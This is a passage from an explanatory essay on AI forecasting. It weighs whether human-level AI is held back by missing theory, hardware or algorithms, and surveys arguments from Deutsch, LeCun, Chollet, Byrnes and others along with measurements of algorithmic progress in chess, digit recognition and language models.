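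Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, and called it extremely preliminary. Later developments match neither column of the table very well. The training procedure for a language model is short and general, as in the first column. But the model's abilities have grown along with hardware, and the trained network is too complicated for its makers to explain, as in the second. The question seems to need separate answers for the learning method and for what it produces. If so, Minsky could have been right that a mind contains a great many mechanisms but wrong that people would have to design them.

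### A theory of explanation

The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim in *Creative Blocks* (2012). He argues that researchers have made no progress toward human-level AI because they lack a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations. He has no doubt that such AI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, as closely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.

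Programmers normally begin with a specification of what the program should output for each input. Deutsch argues that nobody could write one for a program that is supposed to find a new explanation of dark matter, because whoever could list the correct outputs would already have the explanation. The programmer could not rely on testing the outputs either, because a mind is general only if it can produce ideas that nobody has thought of. Deutsch concludes that before running any algorithms, the programmer needs a theory of which ones can create explanations.

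He also argues that such a theory cannot be about extrapolating from data. Before 2000, he had seen calendar years begin with "19" thousands of times, without exception, but he was not surprised when they changed to "20" because he had an explanation of how calendars work. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess at explanations and criticise their guesses, and that experience only helps them choose among them. He says that expecting human-level AI without knowing how this works is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if builders make them tall enough.

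The calendar example shows that a mind which only continued past patterns would be a poor one, but not that training on data can produce only minds of that kind. A model that has to predict text from before and after 2000 will make fewer errors if it represents how calendars work, so training favours networks that do. This is Branwen's argument about prediction, applied to explanations. Deutsch's point about specifications is harder to answer for handwritten programs than for trained networks, because developers who train a network specify only how to score its attempts and find out afterwards what it can do.

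### What cognitive scientists think is missing

Critics with a background in psychology or machine learning have made narrower claims, which are easier to check because they name the missing parts.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, starts from how little experience people need to learn. One of its examples is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much as the professional player it was compared with, and scored less than a tenth as well. Later versions came close to the human score but still needed about that much play. The network would also have to train again to pursue a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas a person can switch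 at once.

Lake and colleagues think people manage this because they build models of what causes what, and see the game as a world of objects and agents with goals. Infants already have some grasp of objects and agents. People also make new concepts by combining old ones, and they get better at learning as they go. Lake and colleagues want machines with these ingredients, but deliberately take no position on whether people are born with them or acquire them early. This leaves a gap in the case for understanding cognition first, because if a network can acquire causal models and concepts through training, its designers may not need to know how to build them in.

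Yann LeCun, who did much of the early work on neural networks for vision, thinks the main missing part is a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of the system's actions. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that would imagine several courses of action, predict the result of each with the world model, and choose the one with the best predicted result. It would plan at several levels, as a traveller decides to fly to Paris before working out how to reach the airport.

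Nobody can predict every detail of the world, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun proposes that one network turn the present scene into a compact summary and another predict the summary of the next scene. Training rewards accurate predictions, so the summaries tend to leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to turn. Training also needs a safeguard, because a network that gave every scene the same summary would predict perfectly and learn nothing. LeCun does not believe that larger language models will learn to do this from text. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models.

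François Chollet, a software engineer known for his work on deep learning tools, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. A developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. For systems that reach the same level of skill, and leaving out some weights, his formula is roughly:

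intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems master the same puzzle, so a test of skill would rate them equally. For both, the difficulty is 12 and the priors are 2. The first needed 1 unit of experience and scores 12 / (2 + 1) = 4, while the second needed 118 and scores 12 / (2 + 118) = 0.1.

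Chollet thought AI systems lacked the ability to put together a new procedure for a problem unlike any they had seen before. He suggested that they search for short programs that solve the problem, and he created a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to measure progress.

None of these three proposals is a complete theory of thought. LeCun and Chollet largely propose better algorithms, which they test by building things. The proposals support the view that present methods lack something important, but give less support to the idea that a science of the mind has to supply it.

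### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues try to prove that no practical procedure can learn human-like cognition from data.

They make generous assumptions about the engineer, whom they call Dr. Ingenia. She can draw accurate examples of situations paired with what a person might do in them, and she can use any learning method that anyone could invent. Her program only has to pick human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. The one restriction is that her method must be tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the length of the description of a situation. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

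The proof shows that such a method would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable:

1. The problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short program gets every label right, or no program of any reasonable size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems with no known fast solution.
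2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a tractable method. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, and give them to her method.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. If a perfect short program exists, her method must find something that beats chance, at least after a few attempts. If no program can beat chance, hers won't either. The two cases are easy to tell apart. A program that is right 60% of the time will almost never look like a coin toss over 1,000 examples.
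4. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and with it every problem in NP. On the standard assumption that nobody can do that, even with the help of random choices, her method cannot exist.

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), disputes the second step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern, including patterns constructed to be hard to find, but the proof treats them as if they could be human behaviour. It establishes that no tractable method can learn from every possible source of examples. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it might be much easier to learn from than the hardest one.

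The proof therefore proves too much. None of its steps uses any fact about people, so if we replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct name of the animal in the picture", the same four steps would show that no tractable method can learn to tell cats from dogs. Neural networks learned to do this years ago, and they succeed because photographs have a structure that suits such networks.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the argument. The proof would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that the behaviour itself is hard to learn. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a particular learning system to find some patterns more easily than others. As it stands, the theorem is a result about the worst case and doesn't show that human-level AI is out of reach.

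Even if the proof were repaired, it would give little support to the view that cognition must be understood first. A scientist who tried to work out the mind's program from the same examples would face the same barrier as Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues do not offer theory as a shortcut to human-level AI, which they think will not arrive soon by any route.

### The argument from evolution

The main reply to the view that understanding must come first, and the one Moravec relied on, is that evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. A theory of thought therefore cannot be necessary on every route to intelligence.

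Deutsch accepts that creativity evolved, but in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that nobody has reproduced that kind of evolution in a computer, and that when a program appears to evolve something new, the knowledge may have come from the programmer. This was a reasonable doubt about the experiments of the time. However, it changes the claim that cognition must be understood first into a claim about what is practical, so it matters how much compute the search would take.

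The cost of copying evolution directly would be absurd. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the number of neurons alive at one time at about 10^25, mostly in insects. The simplest models of a neuron take about 1,000 FLOP per second. Running that many for a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, would take

10^25 × 10^3 × 3 × 10^16 = 3 × 10^44 FLOP,

about 10^21 times as much as GPT-3's training run. More realistic models of neurons would multiply the figure by a thousand or more, and it leaves out the cost of simulating an environment for the animals to live in.

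Engineers should be able to do much better than evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. Most of those insects contributed nothing to it. Selection is also a crude way to learn, because it depends only on how many descendants an animal leaves. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Language models also start with text written by people, so they can pick up the results of human thought without repeating the history that led to it. Nobody knows how much computation this saves. The figure of 3 × 10^44 is best read as a very loose upper limit on the computation that a search without understanding might need.

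The fact that evolution produced people on Earth may be almost no evidence of how lucky it had to be. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines this flaw in the argument from evolution, known as an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in 10^20. In a large enough universe it will still evolve somewhere, and everyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where it did. They would see the same success in their past if it evolved on every second planet. If the odds are one in 10^20, an engineer who repeated evolution's search once, at full scale, would probably fail.

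How serious this is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if picked at random from all observers who actually exist. Observers will find that intelligence evolved in their past whether it is common or rare, so their existence is not evidence either way. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should instead favour theories in which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily.

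Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't affect. People were bound to find that intelligence had evolved in their own lineage, but not that it had evolved in crows or octopuses. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a flatworm. Shulman and Bostrom, like Salamon and colleagues, argue that complex learning can't be very hard to reach from there, because it evolved separately in several lineages. This evidence doesn't cover the step from no nervous system to a flatworm's, which might have been a fluke, or the last stretch to human-level intelligence, which no octopus or crow has reached.

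The timing of evolution also suggests that few very unlikely steps towards intelligence have happened since nervous systems appeared. If several steps would each normally take far longer than a planet lasts, then on the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the planet becoming uninhabitable. Earth may have about a billion years left for complex life, which suggests gaps of about a billion years, and nervous systems are only around 600 million years old.

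Shulman and Bostrom find that a probabilistic version of the argument survives these corrections largely intact. The selection effect doesn't weaken the argument's most basic point, because evolution had to produce a mind only once to show that one can arise without a designer who understands it.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would use what evolution found, without repeating the search, by scanning a brain in enough detail to build a working model of it and running that model on a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) divide the job into scanning, interpretation and simulation. A laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace each neuron through the slices, find its synapses and estimate their strength. The computer would then calculate how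 every neuron affects the others from one moment to the next.

Copying a brain requires knowing a great deal about its parts, including how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, how synapses change with experience, and which chemical details can be left out. Someone with that knowledge could make the copy without a theory of how the parts add up to thought, just as a person could copy a radio by reproducing each component and connection without knowing why the circuit picks up a station.

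The compute needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^18 FLOP per second for a model that treats neurons as fairly simple units, 10^22 for one that follows the electrical activity along their branches, and 10^25 for one that also tracks their chemistry. All three are far above Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for doing the brain's tasks by any method.

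Brain scanning has advanced enough that in 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons. A simulation also needs more than a map. Biologists have had a map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 neurons, since 1986, but it does not record how strong the connections are or how each cell behaves, and turning it into a faithful simulation has proved very difficult. So emulation replaces one hard scientific problem with another, although researchers can work on the new one in pieces.

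### How hardware lowers the understanding required

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues for understanding intelligence before trying to build it, though he concedes that this isn't strictly necessary. He complains that one school of AI after another found reasons to try to build a mind without knowing how minds work. He compares them to alchemists, who memorised things they could do with acid and never thought of themselves as handicapped by not knowing about atoms. Once scientists understood atoms, chemistry became much easier, and they could tell which goals were possible. In the essay's opening dialogue, someone praises neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answers that people's ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work better.

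He nonetheless accepts that simulating evolution would succeed eventually, even if it took a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. When the essay was reposted years later, a commenter on *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* objected that such extremes were unnecessary, since machine learning already produced algorithms that people did not understand and that beat the alternatives.

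Yudkowsky generalized the concession in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, also from 2008. He suggested that forecasters ask how much understanding AI requires at minimum, rather than how much hardware. This minimum falls as hardware improves. Natural selection is at one end of the scale, with vast computation and no understanding. McCarthy's ideal programmer, with a 1977 computer and a complete theory, would be near the other. Everyone else is in between, and faster machines let them succeed with techniques they understand less well.

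The idea that more compute reduces the understanding needed to build AI explains much of the dispute. Someone who said in 1977 that AI required a theory of cognition may have been right about the computers of 1977, but the claim has to be argued again for each new generation of hardware, and it gets harder to defend each time. The relationship is only qualitative, so it can't be used to work out how much understanding a given amount of compute replaces, or whether today's computers have already reduced the requirement to what developers know.

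Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described AI developers as working in just the way he had warned against. The second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 2*, explains that AI systems are unlike traditional handcrafted software even though they run as code on computers. Pachocki uses almost the same words about OpenAI's models. By 2025 Yudkowsky had come to base his case for understanding on safety. He had already argued in 2008 that faster hardware makes it easier to build a powerful AI but does nothing to make it friendly, so a developer who gets by with less understanding is also less able to predict or control the result.

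## The view that better algorithms are the scarce condition

Computers may already be fast enough for human-level AI, or may soon be. If so, its arrival depends on when somebody finds the right method. McCarthy and Minsky believed that hardware was fast enough or soon would be, but they expected the method to come from a better understanding of thought. Trial and error might also find it.

### Turing's sixty programmers

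In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing asked what it would take for a machine to pass as a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He thought hardware was the smaller obstacle and that the problem was "mainly one of programming".

In 1950, estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of that stored visual memories. He said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, at least against a blind opponent. Engineers could already have built a store of 10^7 bits. He thought machines were probably fast enough too, since their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

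Filling the store was harder. Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working at his rate for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing wanted a quicker way, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil, and Pachocki now describes OpenAI's models in similar terms.

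By about 2000 an ordinary home computer had Turing's figure of 10^9 bits of memory, but nobody had a program that could play the imitation game well. Perhaps programming was the hard part, as Turing said, or perhaps he had underestimated the hardware. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 2.8 × 10^12 bits, about 2,800 times his figure, though a better method might need far fewer. The same doubt applies to Moravec's forecast and every other case in which hardware reached somebody's target and human-level AI did not follow, because until somebody succeeds it is hard to tell whether the method was missing or the hardware estimate was too low.

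### Late software and spare hardware

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examine what would follow if methods were the scarce condition. They start from an argument that they attribute to Moravec, among others:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so more processing power than the human brain has will be cheap within several decades.
2. Once it is cheap, somebody will probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades.
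3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

The second step is the weak one. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk he gave with Shulman, Sandberg points out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without any comparable leap in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI progress depended on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Each experiment depends on the results of the last, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. According to Salamon (2011), most AI researchers of the time also suspected that software was the bottleneck.

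Hardware keeps improving while researchers work on the software. Suppose a human-level program needs 10^17 FLOP per second, the richest project can first afford that much computing power in year 0, and the amount it can afford doubles every two years.

| Year the software is ready | Affordable hardware (FLOP per second) | Copies at once | Copies two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^17 | 1 | 2 |
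| 20 | 10^20 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 40 | 10^23 | about 1 million | about 2 million |

If the software is ready in year 0, the project gains the equivalent of one extra researcher, and ten years later it has 32. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, could then begin only as fast as hardware grew, and people could track its progress. If the software takes forty years, the equivalent of a million researchers appears at once, after decades of disappointing results that gave little warning. Sandberg therefore found it hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive both late and smoothly. He considered the late case dangerous because few societies would be prepared and the leading project would be tempted to skimp on safety. He could think of three remedies: working on the software problem immediately, speeding up brain emulation, or slowing hardware progress.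 He doubted that anybody would want to slow hardware.

The early case looks less gentle now than in 2010, because training a system takes far more compute than running it. A developer who uses 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day training run has hardware that performs about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If one copy of the finished system needs Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, that hardware could run more than 11,000 copies on the day training ends.

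The late case depends on the missing method arriving all at once. If methods instead got a little better every year, and each improvement lowered the amount of hardware a human-level system needs, the first such system would appear as soon as the growing supply of hardware met that falling requirement. However late it came, it would barely fit on the largest machine available, so there would be no hardware overhang. The history of algorithms offers some evidence on whether they improve gradually or in rare jumps.

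### New chess programs on old computers

An experimenter can measure the effect of better algorithms alone by running a new program on an old computer. Chess suits this well because programs and people have Elo ratings on the same scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) uses Stockfish 8, a program from 2016. It had a rating of 3,302 when it examined about 17.5 million positions before each move. Hippke matched it against a copy that had half as much time, recorded how many points the slower copy lost, and repeated this until he had halved the time twelve times. Some of the results are:

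| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

The first halving of positions per move lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points, while the last lowered it by 335. Kasparov was rated about 2,860 when he lost to Deep Blue, so Stockfish needed to search between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move to match him.

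Hippke then looked up how fast old processors run Stockfish. *Measuring hardware overhang*, his first attempt, had used a cruder measure of processor speed and put the program at Kasparov's level on a 1994 machine. The direct measurements moved the date to 1997. The chess programs people had on their PCs did not play that well until about 2006, so the better methods were worth roughly nine years of hardware progress. Hippke warns that his match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few for machines this old.

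He also tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), where the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the 2021 version. Over those eight years, the speed of a good home processor rose eightfold. Eight is three doublings and 32 is five, so better methods supplied five of the eight doublings in effective compute, or about 60%. Hippke, who calculated in Elo points, attributes 50% to 70% of the improvement to better methods. He tested only very fast games. The 2021 version also contains a small neural network, and he didn't count the compute used to train it.

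These experiments measure slightly different things. Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) separates three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Running a new program on an old machine measures only the first. An old program on a new machine is at a further disadvantage because nobody designed it to use so much computing power.

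The shares of progress credited to methods and hardware can depend heavily on the level of performance considered, so a claim about them is incomplete unless it states that level. Going by Hippke's graphs, a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning it by far more than a thousandfold. By 1995 standards, then, hardware contributed much more. But extra compute improved the old program so little that it was nearly useless for playing at the level of 2015.

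### Reading digits with the methods of 2022

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 small images, and took three days to train on a workstation. It misread 5% of the test images. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt it in 2022 to find out what 33 years of research had added. The original images were lost, so he made similar ones from a newer collection. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test images, or 4.09%.

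Karpathy first kept the amount of data fixed and changed only the methods. A modern measure of error and a modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, brought the error rate down to 3.59%. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more varied examples, lowered it to 2.19%. He then reduced the number of mistakes to 32 by adding a simpler kind of artificial neuron and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them.

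| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods and amount of data | 4.09% |
| Modern methods, same amount of data | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, about 7 times the data | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, about 7 times the data | 1.25% |

The modern methods made training almost four times as long, which would have meant nearly twelve days on the 1989 workstation. The extra data lengthened it more. Karpathy trained the old network on 50,000 images for 100 rounds, which required about 30 times as much computation as the original and would have taken roughly three months on the workstation.

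Faster hardware alone did not improve accuracy. Karpathy's laptop trained the original network in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast as in 1989, but the network made about as many mistakes as before. Repeating the training images more often didn't help much either. Karpathy thought any further large gains would have to come from a larger network, which he did not test, and that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make more progress.

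On this small task, better methods cut errors by 60% using four times the compute, which is a large gain for that much compute. But they refined a basic recipe, a layered network trained by backpropagation, that developers were still using in 2022. That recipe was the most important idea, and it had been available since 1989, so for most of those 33 years developers were short of data, computing power and refinements.

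### Six fields compared

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from a wider range of problems than chess and digit recognition.

| Field | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Game playing | Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone of handicap a year over three. Hardware was responsible for about half of each. |
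| Physics simulation | About half of the improvement came from hardware. |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades while computing power rose 10,000-fold. Hardware's share is unclear. |
| Operations research | Some programs for planning and scheduling problems doubled in speed each year on the same hardware. |
| Logic problems | Programs in recent competitions improved by 5% to 15% a year. |
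| Machine learning | Gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply, though some vision tasks had recently sped up. |

Overall, better algorithms contributed about 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined progress. Most of the improvements to algorithms were small, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

Grace warns that these figures probably overstate progress. People write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and problems picked afterwards showed faster progress than problems picked in advance. In one much-quoted example, computers solved a production-planning problem 43 million times as fast after 15 years, with hardware contributing a factor of 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. Qualities that are easy to measure also tend to improve faster than vaguer ones that people may care about more. The figures are old too, and AI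 Impacts noted in 2017 that machine learning had moved faster since Grace collected them.

Taken at face value, the survey gives only mixed support to the view that algorithms are scarce. Methods matter a great deal, but in these fields they improved steadily alongside hardware, and steady improvement would prevent an overhang. The main reply is that computers could already solve the problems in all six fields to some extent. Years of small gains on a known problem are weak evidence about how long people must wait for the first method that works on a new one. Sandberg's rare inventions would mostly be first methods for new problems.

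### Better hardware may make better software findable

Hanson was struck that, in Grace's results, algorithms had improved at close to the same rate as computer chips, within a factor of about two, even though the two are developed very differently. Huge companies make chips with enormous research budgets, while many small groups make algorithms, each concentrating on its own problem and copying from the others. In 2013 he favoured the explanation that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't try most of them until they have more computing power. He added that some good algorithms may already be known but do so much preparatory work that they are worth using only on a big machine.

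If Hanson is right, the apparent shortage of methods is partly a shortage of compute. Individual processors had nearly stopped getting faster, but computers kept gaining more processors working in parallel. He therefore predicted that algorithms that run in parallel would keep improving at the old rate, while those that run one step at a time would improve more slowly. Once progress in parallel hardware slows too, progress in all algorithms should slow. He also inferred that AI systems would have less scope to improve their own algorithms, whereas Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements could make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware.

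Hippke's first experiment shows that a 1997 PC could have run a program good enough to match Kasparov, but it doesn't refute Hanson, because it doesn't show that anybody could have written that program in 1997. Stockfish's developers check proposed changes by having the program play thousands of very fast games against itself, and they need that many games to detect a change worth a few Elo points. On 1997 PCs, each test would have taken far longer or would have had to use much weaker play.

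Karpathy's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. His modern version of the digit reader would have taken nearly twelve days to train in 1989, so a researcher with one workstation could have tried about 30 variations in a year. On his laptop, each takes about six minutes, so he could try 30 in an afternoon. This strongly supports Hanson's view, but ideas still have a role. Shifting the images by a pixel is a simple trick that the researchers of 1989 could have tested in a couple of weeks, if they had thought of it and considered it worth the wait.

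The growth of the computing industry could also explain the coincidence. It brought more money and people into both chip design and programming, and would have sped up both even if neither depended on the other. The rates also agree only loosely, and Grace did not choose the fields at random. Even if Hanson is right about most algorithms, a few inventions may need hardly any experiments. One such invention would be enough for the software-limited argument if it were the one still needed for human-level AI.

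### A human-level program on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the most specific case that hardware is already ample. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates how much compute it would take to run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had known for about three years how to build one. He sees a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough for the system to think at human speed. He sees an 85% chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

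Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate and argues for the low end at each step:

1. Byrnes thinks the brain has nearer 10^14 synapses than 10^15, and that 0.1 spikes per second is a better average than 1, so he puts the spikes crossing synapses each second at 10^14 at most, a tenth of Carlsmith's upper figure.
2. He considers 1 FLOP enough for each spike, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, because some of what synapses do may amount to simple logic.
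3. That gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second, and the graphics card can do 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes regards this as a very conservative upper limit, because a designer who knew the brain's learning algorithm would not have to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with far less work than it would take to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He thinks running the brain's algorithm directly might reduce the computation by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify the number.

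A graphics card must also have enough memory for the system's knowledge. Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, although the brain has a thousand synapses for each of those bits. In 2024 he withdrew that figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and said he was more comfortable with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes. A system that needed that much would not fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

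By the same reasoning, training should take little compute. A person becomes a competent engineer after about twenty years of brain activity. At 10^14 FLOP per second, that is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Byrnes does not explain why language models need so much more training than people, beyond saying that the algorithms differ.

He lists several ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, build human-level AI without it by using enormous amounts of compute, and still not find it years later. He says he may also be confused about memory, in which case synapses could be the right thing to count and the system would need 10 to 100 terabytes. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP per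 second, several thousand times his figure, although it was for a much less demanding standard of human-level AI.

The most important disagreement is again over whether intelligence rests on a few principles or on many special parts. If evolution gave the brain many finely tuned parts, AI may stay less efficient than the brain for a long time. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error. If he is right, the brain is good evidence that ordinary hardware can run human-level AI. It is much weaker evidence about when anyone will find the algorithm, and Byrnes is quite confident that building a system as inventive as von Neumann will require important new ideas.

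## How algorithmic progress is measured, and whether it can be separated from compute

Grace's 2013 survey of six fields estimated that better algorithms accounted for a third to a half of the combined progress from algorithms and hardware. Forecasters want a similar figure for the neural networks behind current AI. They also want to know whether algorithms would keep improving if companies stopped buying more hardware.

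The usual way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and see how far the compute needed for it falls:

1. Choose a level of performance, such as a pretraining loss or a score on a test.
2. For each generation of models, find the smallest amount of training compute with which anybody reached that level.
3. Divide the older amount by the newer one. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.
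4. Convert the gain to a yearly rate.

Suppose the first model to score 50% on some test, in 2023, took 10^24 FLOP to train. In 2024 a developer reaches 50% with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and in 2025 another does it with 4 × 10^22. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of 10^24 / (4 × 10^22) = 25 in two years, or fivefold a year, so it halves about every five months. The 25-fold gain comes from a small training run and might be different in a large one.

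Epoch AI calls this approach "lines on a graph". The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, estimate how much of their improvement came from extra compute, and credit algorithms with the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The share credited to algorithms also includes any errors in the rest of the calculation. Errors are likely because companies often keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy within a year or two.

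### Estimates from 2012 to 2026

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) review earlier estimates in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown compared later networks with AlexNet, which won a major image recognition contest in 2012. They found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. A 2022 study of image recognition found that the compute needed halved every nine months, a faster gain of about 2.5-fold a year.

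Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the best-known estimate for language models, which a team led by Anson Ho made in 2024. The team fitted a statistical model to 231 systems from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Compute contributed more than algorithms over the period. It grew about ten million-fold, while algorithms contributed a gain of about 22,000-fold.

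The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this estimate assumes every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Some laboratories are clearly better than others, and if skill is correlated with the size of training runs, the estimate of how much each contributed will be wrong. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepted that the true rate of growth might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

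Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach in December 2025. They combined 38 tests into one scale of capability, placed 179 models on it, and used this formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting that improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so the estimate is that algorithms improved about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on k, however. Llama 2 alone gives about fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

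Aaron Scher's estimate, also from 2025, was much higher. He divided a general index of AI ability into levels five points apart. For each level, he drew a trend line through the models that, since 2023, had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average, which he rounded to 60. One level gave an absurd rate of about 30,000-fold a year.

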